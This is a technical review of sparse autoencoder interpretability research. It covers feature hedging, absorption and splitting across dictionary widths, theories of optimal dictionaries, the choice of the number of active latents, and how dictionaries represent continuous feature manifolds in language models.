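Narrow dictionaries have a different problem. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that an SAE with too few latents can mix correlated features into one latent. Training does not favour the ideal solution, which is to represent some features cleanly and ignore the rest, because reconstructing two features imperfectly gives a lower squared error than reconstructing only one perfectly.

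Their simplest example has one latent for the same parent and child features f₁ and f₂. Suppose the latent's direction makes an angle θ with f₁, tilted towards f₂, and the SAE reconstructs each input by projecting it onto that direction. If f₁ occurs alone with probability p₁ and both occur with probability p₂, the expected squared error is

p₁ sin²θ + p₂(1 − sin 2θ)

At θ = 0 the latent represents f₁ exactly, and the error is p₂. For a small tilt, the first term grows roughly as θ² while the second falls roughly as 2θ, so a small enough tilt lowers the error if the features ever occur together. The error is lowest where tan 2θ = 2p₂/p₁.

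In the paper's first hierarchical example, p₁ is 0.2 and p₂ is 0.05. The formula gives an angle of about 13 degrees, which lowers the error from 0.05 to 0.038. The latent contains about 0.24 times as much of f₂ as of f₁, which matches the ratio of about a quarter that the researchers found in a trained SAE. If the parent occurs more often with the child than alone, the mixture becomes much worse. With p₁ = 0.1 and p₂ = 0.3, the best direction is 40 degrees from f₁, almost halfway to f₂.

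A stronger sparsity penalty doesn't fix this. Since f₂ never occurs without f₁, tilting the latent towards f₂ doesn't make it fire on more inputs. The penalty helps only if the features are positively correlated but f₂ sometimes occurs alone, because the tilted latent then also fires when f₂ occurs alone. In that case, only a high penalty removed the mixture. When the two features tended to avoid each other, the latent contained a negative amount of f₂, whatever the penalty. With a second latent, the SAE recovered both the positively and the negatively correlated pair perfectly, which confirms that the mixing came from having too few latents.

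*HiPACE* (Zhang, 2026) uses "absorption" for something closer to hedging, in which a parent such as fruit and its children, such as apple and banana, collapse into one shared direction. Suppose k children are active and each differs from the shared direction by α. Using only the shared latent activates k − 1 fewer latents but adds α²k to the error. If the loss includes a penalty of λ per active latent, sharing gives a lower loss when λ exceeds α²k/(k − 1). Sparsity favours the broad latent here but suppresses it in absorption as Chanin and colleagues define it, so the two papers' results about "absorption" are not comparable.

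### Measuring hedging in language models

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so *Feature Hedging* measures hedging indirectly. If an old latent contains part of a feature that lacks its own latent, adding a latent for that feature should remove this part from the old one. The researchers trained an SAE, then trained two copies of it further for the same time, one with 64 added latents and one without. They measured how much the old latents' decoder directions differed between the two copies within the space spanned by the new latents. To allow for noise, they subtracted the same quantity computed with 64 random directions. They call the average result the hedging degree.

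This test uses decoder directions to distinguish hedging from absorption. When a new child latent absorbs part of an existing parent, the parent's encoder row changes but its decoder direction should not.

On layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, the team tested SAE widths from 128 to 65,536 latents. Hedging was far greater in the narrow SAEs, especially those with 4,096 latents or fewer, but was above zero at every width. Layer and sparsity had much less effect on hedging. BatchTopK SAEs hedged more than those with an L1 penalty, possibly because the penalty discourages some mixtures of positively correlated features.

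In a case study, the team added one latent to a dictionary of 8,192, and it came to fire on HTML code that loads CSS style sheets. The old latent that lost the largest component in the new latent's direction responds to "rel", an HTML attribute often used to link to style sheets. The toy model predicts this kind of parent and child, since "rel" can also be used to link to other things.

The random baseline may be too lenient. Training probably changes old latents mainly along directions in which the activations vary a lot, and the new latents are likely to lie along such directions too, so some of the measured overlap could come from ordinary retraining. This matters most for the small overlaps at large widths. Retraining is a less plausible explanation for the steep rise at small widths.

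Whether a mixed latent is wrong also depends on the model. Shi and colleagues point out that a network can itself merge correlated features, in which case a latent that mixes them describes the network correctly. Showing hedging in a real dictionary therefore requires evidence that the model represents the features separately.

### Different damage at each end of the map

In the parent-child case, hedging tilts the coarse latent's direction but leaves it firing on the right inputs. Absorption keeps the latent from firing on some inputs where the parent feature is present, without changing its direction. Making a dictionary narrower reduces absorption but increases hedging, so changing the width alone can't avoid both.

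We can see how this affects the map using 1,000 tokens, of which 200 have the parent feature alone and 50 have both features, the same proportions as in the hedging example. The narrow dictionary has one hedged latent, and the wide dictionary has a parent latent and a child latent with full absorption.

| Latent | Fires on | Cosine with f₁ | Cosine with hedged latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow: hedged parent | 250 tokens | 0.97 | 1 |
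| Wide: absorbed parent | 200 tokens | 1 | 0.97 |
| Wide: child | 50 tokens | 0.71 | 0.85 |

Both wide latents map to the hedged one by direction and by inclusion. They cover its 250 tokens without overlapping, so they meet Zhang and colleagues' definition of a split. Their average contribution has a cosine similarity above 0.999 with the hedged latent. Neither dictionary, however, has a latent that represents the parent feature correctly. Good agreement between widths is therefore weak evidence that the latents correspond to features of the model.

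Within the wide dictionary, absorption hides the relation between parent and child. The child feature never occurs without the parent feature, but their latents never fire together. Searching that dictionary for parents by inclusion would therefore give the pair a score of 0 instead of 1.

Comparing the absorbed latent with a clean parent latent from another dictionary doesn't reliably reveal the gap either. In the model of absorption from *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, the two latents have the same direction. If a share φ of the clean latent's squared activation falls on the absorbed tokens, the cosine similarity between their firing patterns is √(1 − φ). When φ is 20%, the similarity is still 0.89, which would pass most thresholds.

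### Repairing an absorbed parent

The parent feature isn't lost from an absorbed dictionary, because other latents still supply its direction. To recover it, one has to find those latents and add back only the part that belongs to the parent. If g is the parent's direction, with length one, the repaired strength on an input is

s = z_parent + Σ zᵢ(dᵢ · g)

where the sum runs over the absorbing latents.

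Suppose 1,000 tokens begin with S and each has the parent feature at strength 1. The parent latent fires on 900 of them and misses the other 100, which are 60 tokens of "short" and 40 of "street". The dictionary also has latents for snakes and for words about size. The numbers are invented, but the absorbing latents' cosines with g are between about 0.05 and 0.15, the range that Chanin and colleagues report for most real cases.

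| Latent | Fires on | Strength | Cosine with g | Amount of g supplied | Add back? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| short | 60 "short" tokens | 10 | 0.10 | 1 | yes |
| street | 40 "street" tokens | 8 | 0.125 | 1 | yes |
| snake | 30 "snake" tokens, where the parent also fires | 3 | 0 | 0 | no |
| size | 60 "short" tokens and 140 of "long" and "tall" | 2 | 0 | 0 | no |

Adding "short" and "street" restores the parent's firing pattern, which then covers all 1,000 tokens with strength 1 on each. The size latent also fires where the parent has a gap, but it supplies none of the parent's direction, and including it would add 140 tokens that don't begin with S. The snake latent is a child that hasn't absorbed anything, so there is nothing to add back.

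Adding the whole contribution of the "short" latent would be a mistake, because its cosine with g is 0.10. Only 1% of its squared length therefore lies along the parent's direction, and most of the rest concerns the word itself. The real latent 1085 has a cosine of 0.12 with the S probe, which gives about 1.4%. A rule that links latents only if their directions have a cosine above 0.7 would miss absorbing latents like these.

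The formula also handles partial absorption. In the toy run with varying strengths, the parent latent supplied 0.22 of the parent feature and the child latent the remaining 0.78. Chanin and colleagues suggest extending their metric with similar sums over several latents and a threshold for how much of the probe's direction the absorbing latents must supply.

Repairing the parent latent requires knowing where it should have fired. The first-letter experiment used a probe for this, but most features have no labels to train one on. The parent latent in a narrow dictionary may fire across the whole class, which would reveal the gaps. However, its direction is a poor choice for g because hedging tilts it towards common children. In the two-feature example, the hedged direction gives a repaired strength of 1.20 on tokens with the child and 1 on the others, although the parent feature has strength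 1 on both. The wide parent's direction gives 1 on both. For this example, the best repair therefore combines the narrow dictionary's firing pattern with the wide dictionary's direction.

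## Why sparse training splits features, and whether splitting ends

Absorption lowers the training loss because one latent for a common combination adds less to the loss than two latents for its parts. The same effect explains much of feature splitting, but two recent theories differ on whether splitting ends. In one, it continues until nearly every input has its own latent. In the other, it stops at a fixed set of features, and coarse latents that disappeared during splitting return.

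### What two latents cost

Two latents, one along each axis, can rebuild the activation vector (1, 0.5) with strengths of 1 and 0.5, so the L1 penalty applies to a total of 1.5. A single latent pointing along the vector rebuilds it with a strength of √(1² + 0.5²), or about 1.118. Ignoring the slight shrinkage that the penalty causes, both reconstructions are perfect, but the penalty is about 25% smaller with the single latent.

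This works for any two positive strengths a and b, because √(a² + b²) is always less than a + b. The reduction grows with the number of parts. For a vector with nine equal perpendicular parts of strength 1, the activations sum to 9 with a latent for each part and to 3 with one latent for the whole. Training a TopK SAE similarly favors a combined latent, since it takes up only one of the k places.

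A dictionary's width limits how far splitting can go. If ten words can each occur in any of the same ten topics, a dictionary needs 20 latents to represent words and topics separately and 100 to represent every pair. Differences in relative strength add to the number, because a latent along (1, 0.5) can also reconstruct (2, 1) but not (1, 1). A narrow dictionary only has room for the most valuable combinations, and a wider one has room for more.

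### Why a parent and child cannot both be optimal

The same arithmetic gives Dorrell's result that in an optimal dictionary, no latent fires only when another particular latent fires. His setting has no encoder, so he can freely choose the unit-length directions and the best non-negative strengths for each input.

Suppose a dictionary has a latent for dogs and one for labradors, and the labrador latent fires only where the dog latent does. As in the derivation of absorption, we can add a small multiple ε of the dog direction to the labrador latent's direction. If the labrador latent has strength z, lowering the dog latent's strength by εz keeps the reconstruction the same. Scaling the labrador latent's new direction back to length one raises its strength by about εz cos θ, where θ is the angle between the two original directions. The total strength therefore falls by about εz(1 − cos θ),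 which is positive unless cos θ is 1. In that case the two latents have the same direction and could be replaced by one.

If the labrador latent sometimes fires alone, the shift runs into a problem, because the dog latent would need a negative strength there. The way around this is to raise the dog latent's strength on every input and let the decoder's bias cancel the increase, which adds to the penalty everywhere. Weighing this cost against the saving gives Dorrell's condition for a pair of latents:

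1 − cos θ ≤ (greatest strength of "labrador" where "dog" is silent) / (average strength of "labrador" over all inputs)

If labrador never fires alone, the right side is zero, so only identical directions satisfy the condition. The full version covers all the other latents at once instead of one at a time.

Splitting and absorption both satisfy the condition by replacing the overlapping pair with latents that never fire together. Splitting gives each breed its own latent. Absorption does the same for some breeds and keeps a general latent for the remaining dogs. Leaving labradors out of the dictionary doesn't help either, because a related condition on the reconstruction error then forces an optimal dog latent to tilt towards the labrador direction, which is a form of hedging.

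Dorrell tested the condition on an L1-trained SAE with 24,576 latents for layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, using about 65,000 tokens from the same kind of web text as the SAE's training data. About 3,700 latents fired on more than 0.5% of these tokens, and none of their roughly 14 million ordered pairs violated the condition. Lowering the cutoff to 0.2% gave 77 million pairs, also with no violations.

These numbers are weaker evidence than they seem, because the condition is easy to meet. If the labrador latent fires on 1% of tokens with strength 1, its average strength is 0.01. The left side cannot exceed 2, so the latent meets the condition if it fires alone on just one token at a strength of 0.02, and latents often fire weakly on unrelated tokens.

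However, when Dorrell applied the same SAE to activations from other layers, 146 pairs violated the condition at layer 4 and 22 did at layer 6. French text also produced violations. One latent normally responds to foreign words in English text, but on French Wikipedia it fires so widely that it is active whenever a latent for "as" and "like" is. Because the test can detect nesting, finding none on the training distribution is informative, though it doesn't prove that the dictionary is optimal.

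### One latent per ray

With unlimited width, a dictionary can always add a latent that replaces a combination of others. If an input activates two latents with different directions, a new latent aligned with that input reconstructs it equally well with less total activation. In the best possible dictionary, each input therefore activates at most one latent. Inputs can share a latent only if they lie on the same ray from the decoder's bias, so that they differ only in strength.

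Dorrell shows that, for a small penalty, the best position for the bias is the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the inputs. Inputs very close to the bias activate no latents, because a latent would add more to the penalty than it removed from the error. He also derives a stopping rule, under which a locally optimal dictionary gains nothing from more latents once no input's reconstruction error is longer than a threshold set by the penalty.

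In this theory, splitting ends, and for simple data it ends early. Dorrell trained a dictionary of 30 latents on points that form a cross in a plane, and only four latents ever activated, one for each arm. But two activation vectors from a language model will rarely lie on exactly the same ray, so splitting would end close to one latent per input. For the 8 billion vectors that Bricken and colleagues used, that could mean 8 billion latents, about 60,000 times as many as in their widest dictionary. This limit shows which way the penalty pushes, but it is a poor guide to what a dictionary of practical width contains. A real SAE's one-layer encoder might also be unable to pick out a single latent for each input, as Till suspected.

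### Counting bits instead of strength

An earlier proposal replaces the sparsity penalty with a cost under which splitting doesn't always pay. In *Interpretability as Compression*, Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024) imagine sending activation vectors to someone who has the decoder, and count the bits needed. Each active latent requires some bits to identify it and some to give its strength, so a rough upper limit per token is

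bits = L × (B + log₂ D)

where L is the number of active latents, B is the number of bits per strength and D is the width. A wider dictionary costs more because each latent takes more bits to identify.

For a GPT-2 SAE with 65 active latents out of 25,000, and 7 bits for each latent's strength, the description takes 1,405 bits. Sending GPT-2's 768 activations directly at the same precision takes 5,376. At the sparse extreme, a dictionary could have one latent for every possible sequence of 128 tokens. Ayonrinde and colleagues report 13,993 bits for this case, but they seem to have multiplied the bits for the latent's strength by the bits for identifying it, instead of adding them. Their formula gives about 2,006. The ordinary SAE still has the shortest description, although the comparison favors it because its reconstruction is imperfect.

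They then compare two ways of representing features A and B, which can each be present or absent. One dictionary has a latent for each feature, and the other has three mutually exclusive latents, for A alone, B alone and both together. The second dictionary always has fewer active latents on average. To count bits, we add up the entropy of each latent's on-off state, H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), where p is how often the latent fires.

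Suppose A and B each occur on 10% of inputs:

| Both occur on | Average active latents, two-latent dictionary | Average active latents, three-latent dictionary | Bits, two-latent dictionary | Bits, three-latent dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of inputs (independent) | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.938 | 0.954 |
| 5% of inputs | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.938 | 0.859 |

When A and B are independent, splitting makes the dictionary sparser but uses more bits. It uses fewer bits once A and B occur together on more than about 2.5% of inputs, which is 2.5 times the rate expected by chance.

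However, counting bits this way can favor absorption, where the latent for a parent feature stays off when its child is present. Suppose A occurs on 10% of inputs and B occurs on half of those and nowhere else. Separate latents for A and B take 0.755 bits per input, while latents for "A without B" and "B" take only 0.573, so absorption gives the shorter description. If the sender gives B's state only when A is present, the separate latents take 0.569 bits, slightly less than with absorption. Ayonrinde and colleagues see such savings as a reason to build parent-child links into the dictionary.

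They also trained SAEs on handwritten digits and compared those with the same reconstruction error. The SAE with the shortest description had latents for pen strokes. Wider, sparser SAEs had latents that looked like whole digits, and narrower, denser ones had latents for small fragments. Anthropic had earlier looked for an elbow in the reconstruction error of similar digit dictionaries and found none, so description length can single out a width where reconstruction error alone does not.

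### Atoms and the recovery principle

Peng and colleagues begin with an assumption about the model instead of the training loss. They postulate that every representation is exactly a sum of a few atomic features:

f(x) = A z(x)

Here f(x) is the model's vector for a text x, and the M columns of A are the atoms' directions. The strengths z(x) are never negative, and at most K of them are above zero. The directions must be distinct enough that, for any list v with at most 2K nonzero entries, Av is at least γ times as long as v, where γ is a fixed number between 0 and 1. This ensures that f(x) determines which atoms are active and how strongly.

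If the texts cover every combination of K atoms thoroughly enough, there is little choice about which atoms to use. Peng and colleagues prove that no equally distinct dictionary can describe f exactly with fewer than K active features, and that any such dictionary with fewer than M features must use at least 2K of them on some text. They illustrate this with someone who sees a tree by a sidewalk every day. The word "sidewalktree" would describe that view concisely, but describing a tree elsewhere would then require a second word, "nosidewalk", to cancel the sidewalk.

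A real SAE is probably too narrow to hold every atom. The recovery principle states that it should still recover the atoms that are common enough compared with all those it has no room for. Let p₁, p₂ and so on be the shares of texts on which each atom is active, from the most common atom to the rarest. For a dictionary of width m, the tail mass is

T(m) = pₘ₊₁ + pₘ₊₂ + … + p_M

and the theorem guarantees the recovery of atom i if

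pᵢ ≥ C · T(m)

where C does not depend on m or M. Widening the dictionary shrinks T(m), so more atoms meet the condition and those that already met it still do. A wider dictionary should therefore keep the common features and add rarer ones.

The theorem requires a reconstruction error within a constant factor of the best possible and at most K active latents. It also requires that, for any two atoms, each sometimes occurs without the other, which rules out parent-child pairs. Peng and colleagues prove a separate version for families of one parent and two children, in which one child is active at a time. That version guarantees the right firing patterns but not the right directions, because one can subtract part of the parent's direction from a child's and increase the parent's strength to compensate, without changing when either fires.

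These guarantees are weak. If pᵢ is proportional to 1/i², the tail mass is roughly proportional to 1/m, and the theorem covers only about the first √(m/C) atoms. Even if C were 1, that would be 64 atoms for a dictionary of 4,096 latents and 362 for one of 131,072. SAEs recovered a much larger share in the researchers' simulations, so training can probably recover more atoms than the theorem guarantees.

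### Molecules

Peng and colleagues explain why parents disappear at medium widths by describing some latents as molecules, whose directions mix several atoms. The dictionaries for pets, dogs and cats illustrate the sequence they have in mind. The narrowest has one latent for the whole family, a wider one has a latent for each parent-child combination, and the widest has separate latents for the parent and the children.

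The table gives a real example, using words that begin with "a". For each latent, it shows the direction in terms of latents from the widest dictionary and the share of words with each prefix on which the latent fires.

| Width | Direction | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 0.91 a + 0.11 as + 0.08 ab + smaller parts | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 0.92 a + 0.10 ah | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
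| 2,048 | 0.85 ab + 0.36 a | 0% | 87% | under 1% | 0% |
| 2,048 | 0.84 ap + 0.34 a | 0% | under 1% | 89% | 0% |
| 2,048 | 0.79 as + 0.36 a | 3% | under 1% | 0% | 78% |
| 131,072 | a | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |
| 131,072 | ab | 0% | 75% | 0% | 0% |

At width 2,048, one latent, the parent, still points mainly in the "a" direction but does not fire on most words beginning with "ab", "ap" or "as". Each of these prefixes has its own latent, which supplies some of the "a" direction. The parent still fires on every "ah" word, probably because no other latent covers them. As in absorption, the parent keeps its direction but not its firing pattern. In the widest dictionary, a latent for "a" again fires on nearly all the words, alongside latents for the longer prefixes.

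The directions in the table can't show that the widest dictionary has reached the atoms, because Peng and colleagues used its latents as stand-ins for atoms, which makes them pure by definition. The latents that best detect prefixes starting with "a" provide independent evidence. The median cosine similarity between their directions fell from 0.144 at width 32,768 to 0.008 at width 131,072, as expected if molecules that share a parent break up. But k also doubled between those two dictionaries, from 64 to 128, and might explain the drop.

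Molecules can also mix only loosely related features. One latent at width 4,096 responds to mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and the Transformers franchise, each of which has its own latent in the widest dictionary. Peng and colleagues suspect that the San Francisco latents in Claude 3 Sonnet are molecules too. If so, Anthropic's sparsity penalty was too strong, and a weaker one might have produced separate latents for the city and for what distinguishes each place in it.

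### Tests from 512 to 131,072 latents

Peng and colleagues tested their predictions with TopK SAEs of nine widths, trained on embeddings that the models gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b produced from 90 million texts.

If wider dictionaries keep the common features, many latents in a narrow dictionary should have a match at every larger width. The researchers started from dictionaries with 4,096 latents and looked for one-to-one matches with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each of the five wider dictionaries. They found a match in all five for 72.6% of the Gemini latents and 69.4% of the Nemotron latents. Matching by firing patterns instead gave 59.7% and 66.4%. Latents that fire more often were more likely to persist, as the recovery principle predicts.

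About 70% is well above the 42% agreement that Paulo and Belrose found between two seeds at the same width. The figures aren't directly comparable, though, because Paulo and Belrose used a stricter test and a wider dictionary, and studied a language model's activations on single tokens.

This is good evidence that widening a dictionary doesn't simply replace its coarse latents with finer ones, but weaker evidence for a consistent map. The researchers matched each pair of widths separately, so a latent's partners in two wider dictionaries need not match each other. The persistent latents also make up only about 2% of the widest dictionary, and their persistence doesn't show that every other latent has a parent among them.

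To test whether parent features return, the researchers used one set of examples to find the latent that best predicted each label in their hierarchies, then measured that latent's F1 on another set. F1 for words beginning with "a" dipped at medium widths, but the dip disappeared when they allowed the smaller SAEs as many active latents as the largest ones. They conclude that splitting may result mainly from limiting active latents too tightly.

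That result also complicates the claim that greater width brings parents back. In the runs with the dip, k was 32 for widths up to 4,096, 64 for the next three widths and 128 for the two widest. The higher k may therefore have contributed as much to the parent's return as the extra latents did.

Peng and colleagues found many apparent hierarchies in the widest dictionary for Gemini. They used correlations in when latents fire to extract 114,762 parent-child pairs, with chains such as food, potatoes and hash browns, or music, jazz and John Coltrane. Dorrell, by contrast, found no nested pairs among the frequent latents of an L1-trained SAE, although the two used different criteria and models.

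All of these tests use embeddings of whole texts. Most work on splitting uses a language model's activations at each token. The researchers list such activations as the natural next test.

### Choosing the number of active latents

The damage a low k can do is easiest to see when the true features are known. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) created artificial activations from 50 perpendicular features with random correlations, with an average of 11 active at a time. They trained BatchTopK SAEs with k set to 5, 11 and 18. With k at 11, the SAE learned every feature exactly. With k at 18, it learned many correctly but mixed others together, and with k at 5, every latent was a mixture of features.

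With k at 5, the trained dictionary had a lower reconstruction error (2.73) than a dictionary of the true features (4.88). In a smaller experiment, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso started an SAE at the true features, with k slightly too low, and training moved it away from them. When one feature tended to occur with the others, their latents each gained some of its direction, or a negative amount of it when the feature tended to occur without them. Researchers often compare SAEs by their reconstruction error at a given sparsity, which in cases like these would lead them to reject the correct dictionary.

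Starting training with k too high is safer than starting with it too low. An SAE whose k fell from 20 to 11 during training still learned the right features, but one whose k rose from 2 to 11 kept many wrong ones.

Nobody knows the true number of active features in a language model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose an indirect measure, the average absolute cosine similarity between all pairs of directions in the dictionary. If latents contain parts of the same features, their directions should be less perpendicular. In the artificial data, the average was lowest at the correct k. In dictionaries of 32,768 latents for Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, it rose sharply when k fell below about 200. SAEs with k near 200 were also the best at predicting known properties of text from a few latents. Many public SAEs have fewer than 100 active latents per token, so they may well be too sparse. (Description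 length can't settle the choice of k at a given width, because it only allows comparisons between SAEs with nearly equal reconstruction error.)

The measure is better at ruling out a low k than at finding the best one. For one layer of Gemma-2-2B, it hardly changed over a wide range of higher k. At another layer, some latents seemed cleaner at k = 750 than at k = 200 while others seemed more mixed, so there may be no single k that suits every latent. The measure also works best if the model's own features are nearly perpendicular. If they come in clusters with similar directions, as Bricken and colleagues conjectured, the dictionary with the lowest average similarity may not be the right one.

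### Why the theories give opposite answers

The two theories don't contradict each other, because they make different assumptions:

| | One latent per ray | Recovery of atoms |
|---|---|---|
| Sparsity | penalty on total strength | at most K active latents |
| Width | unlimited | smaller than the number of atoms |
| Data | any finite set of vectors | sums of atoms in many combinations |
| Directions | may be nearly parallel | must remain distinct |
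| Parent beside child | never optimal | recovered if the family is common enough |

The form of sparsity matters most for parent latents. Shifting even a little of the parent's direction into the child lowers an L1 penalty, but a limit on the number of active latents rewards the shift only if the parent turns off completely. The parent can turn off without causing reconstruction error only if its strength is in a fixed proportion to the child's. The hierarchical theorem of Peng and colleagues assumes that the two strengths vary too much for this, and that the limit, K, is high enough for both latents to fire.

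Their requirement that directions be distinct also excludes the dictionary Dorrell reaches in the limit. The requirement implies that no two directions have a cosine similarity above 1 − γ², which is 0.75 if γ is 0.5, but a dictionary with one latent per ray would contain many nearly parallel directions. Ordinary SAE training has no such requirement, and the wide dictionaries of Bricken and colleagues contained clusters of similar directions.

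For SAEs of practical width, the evidence favours one claim by Peng and colleagues, that a coarse latent need not disappear if enough latents can fire. Nobody knows whether the fine latents ever stop splitting. Those in the 131,072-latent dictionaries might split further in a dictionary of a million, and a continuous quantity may have no smallest parts.

Both theories also describe dictionaries at or near the optimum, which training may not reach. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, trained L1 SAEs on artificial data with 256 features, some nested in pairs, in 64 dimensions. Theory predicts that the best dictionary for two nested features has one latent for the parent and one for the parent and child together. None of the 200 SAEs had a latent that met the criterion for representing such a combination, and none recovered all the features.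 Another 3,300 runs with a more usual training procedure gave the same result, although a third of those SAEs were too narrow to recover every feature.

The SAEs in the 200 main runs reconstructed the data almost perfectly, but the share of their latents that were active was 10 to 28 times too high. The typical feature had a cosine similarity of only 0.47 to 0.73 with its closest latent, depending on the settings. Doubling the training time for one group made almost no difference. This was a hard test, with up to eight features active on average in only 64 dimensions and a basic type of SAE, so Plascencia's result may not carry over to language models. But it shows that an SAE can reconstruct its inputs well without learning either the atoms or the combinations that the theories predict.

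## Splitting along a continuous range

A dictionary could have separate latents for the 1960s, 1970s and 1980s, just as it could for spaniels, terriers and poodles. Dog breeds are distinct kinds, but dates lie along a continuous range, which a dictionary could also divide into seven-year spans or at any other points. A network may represent such a quantity as a curve or surface in activation space, which researchers call a feature manifold. The decade latents would then cover different parts of a single manifold that has no natural divisions.

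### Alternatives or corners

A commenter on Bussmann and Leask's stitching post asked whether a latent that splits into three becomes three alternatives, like breeds of dog, or three corners of a triangle, like red, green and blue, which the network mixes to represent anything in between. The commenter suggested counting how often the new latents fire together. If each fires on 1% of tokens, two unrelated latents would fire together on about 0.01%. Alternatives should fire together about that rarely, while two corners should fire together on a large share of the tokens where either fires.

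For days of the week, the commenter predicted a split first into three latents, which are enough to span the plane of a circle, and then into seven. The researchers described a weekday split in reply, but they compared only two widths, so their example didn't settle whether the prediction was right.

*Compositionality and Ambiguity*, by Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom, measured co-firing more widely, in GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2-2B. Most latents were independent, but a small fraction formed clusters that fired together more often than chance. According to the paper, the latents in these clusters mark out interpretable subspaces, as corners mark out a shape. In GPT-2 Small, the clusters became smaller and rarer as dictionaries grew.

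Latents that rarely fire together may be true alternatives or pieces of one continuous range, so this test can't show that wider dictionaries replace corners with true alternatives. For example, if seven latents each cover one stretch of a temperature scale, they will rarely fire together, because a single temperature falls in only one or two stretches. Distinguishing pieces of a range from kinds requires varying the quantity gradually. If the latents are pieces of a range, one latent's strength should fall as its neighbor's rises near the boundary between them. Retraining the dictionary should also move the boundaries, unless something in the data fixes them.

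### Covering a circle with latents

Suppose a network represents the time of day as a point on a circle of radius 1, and a dictionary has n latents spaced evenly around it. If only one latent may fire at a time, the best reconstruction of a point at angle φ from the nearest direction has strength cos φ and leaves a squared error of sin²φ. The average error over the circle is

1/2 − (n / 4π) sin(2π/n)

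which is close to π²/(3n²) when n is large.

If two neighbouring latents can fire together, three latents are enough to reconstruct every point exactly. Adding more still lowers the L1 penalty, because the average total strength with n latents is tan(π/n) / (π/n), which falls towards 1 as n grows.

| Latents on the circle | Cosine between neighbours | Average squared error, one active | Average total strength, two active |
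|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −0.50 | 0.293 | 1.65 |
| 6 | 0.50 | 0.087 | 1.10 |
| 12 | 0.87 | 0.023 | 1.02 |
| 24 | 0.97 | 0.006 | 1.006 |
| 48 | 0.99 | 0.001 | 1.001 |

Each doubling of n cuts the error to about a quarter, and the improvement never suddenly stops, so no value of n is natural. The positions of the latents are also arbitrary, since rotating them all by the same angle leaves both measures unchanged. Two random seeds could easily give different latents for the same circle.

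This also rules out a consistent map between widths. Twelve latents divide the circle into 30-degree arcs, and 18 divide it into 20-degree arcs. However the two sets are rotated, at least six of the smaller arcs cross a boundary between larger ones and so have no single parent.

There is also no single parent latent for the whole circle. The n directions sum to zero, so their average has no direction, and any direction in the plane points away from half of the circle. The coarse object is the circle, or the plane that contains it, and a projection can only send each latent to the arc it covers. A parent latent can exist if all the points share an extra component, as Monday and Thursday are both weekdays, but it represents the category and carries no information about position on the circle.

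Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove a more general version of this cost. Suppose a feature varies in all directions within a d-dimensional subspace, at least locally, and at most k latents can fire for it. If k is below d, keeping the largest error below ε requires at least

C (t/ε)^((d − k)/k)

directions, where t is the feature's strength and C doesn't depend on ε. With d = 2 and k = 1, halving the error doubles this minimum. With d = 6 and k = 2, halving the error quadruples it. Once k reaches d, only d directions are necessary. The proof allows negative strengths, which ordinary SAEs don't have, and this is why exact reconstruction of the circle takes three latents instead of two.

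They also prove that an L1 penalty favours extra directions even when a dictionary already has enough to reconstruct the feature, much as it favours single latents for common combinations. This proof doesn't cover TopK SAEs.

### When extra width goes into one manifold

In a dictionary for a real model, a latent used to divide a circle like the one Michaud and colleagues studied more finely can't be used for a feature that doesn't have a latent yet. In the table's one-active case, going from 12 to 13 latents lowers the error by about 0.0033 whenever the circle feature is present, whereas a latent for a missing feature of strength 1 lowers the error by 1 whenever that feature is present. Adding a thirteenth latent to the circle is therefore the better choice only if the circle feature is more than about 300 times as common as the missing feature. For a twenty-fifth latent, it must be more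 than about 2,200 times as common.

Manifolds with more dimensions can take up far more width, because their error falls more slowly as they are split into more pieces. With one active latent, the average squared error on a d-dimensional surface split into n pieces falls roughly as n^(−2/d). Suppose the i-th most common ordinary feature occurs with frequency proportional to 1/i². Width is best divided when one more piece and one more ordinary feature would lower the error equally. At that point, if i ordinary features have been learned, n is proportional to i^(2d/(d + 2)).

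In this simple model, a dictionary with ten times as many ordinary features would split a circle into about 4.6 times as many pieces, so the circle's share of the dictionary would shrink. It would split a four-dimensional surface into about 22 times as many pieces, and eventually most of the new latents would go to that surface. The threshold between these outcomes is two dimensions, but it depends on how quickly feature frequencies fall, which nobody has measured directly, and on the limit of one active latent per manifold.

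### Manifolds in Llama

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) looked for such pieces in Llama 3.1 8B. They varied one quantity at a time in a fixed sentence, such as the number in a statement about today's temperature, and recorded the activation at the last token in layer 19. Temperatures and ages lay along lines, days of the week around a circle, years along a helix, and colours on a curved surface. When they moved activations along several of these manifolds, the probabilities of relevant words changed smoothly, so the model's output depends on the position along the manifold.

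They distinguish three ways in which an SAE can represent a manifold:

- In capture, a small fixed group of latents spans the subspace and fires across the whole manifold.
- In shattering, each latent covers its own region and rarely fires with the others.
- In dilution, several overlapping latents cover each region, and the total is much larger than the dimension of the subspace.

To tell these apart, they fit an Ising model, which comes from physics and assigns a coupling to each pair of latents. The coupling is positive if the two fire together more than their frequencies and their links to other latents would explain, and negative if they tend to exclude each other. Capture gives mostly positive couplings, shattering gives mostly negative ones, and dilution gives a mixture. Couplings are an improvement on raw counts because latents that fire almost everywhere can distort the counts. But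 a negative coupling doesn't show whether two latents cover pieces of a range or kinds in a category.

On artificial data with 48 known manifolds, TopK SAEs captured the manifolds best at an intermediate k. At higher k, more latents fired at each point than were needed, and each one's role became less specific.

Bhalla and colleagues trained five types of SAE on Llama, with 32,768 or 65,536 latents. For each manifold, they added latents one at a time, always choosing the one that explained the most remaining variance. Reconstruction levelled off only after they had added many more latents than the manifold's subspace had dimensions, so they classify these SAEs as diluted.

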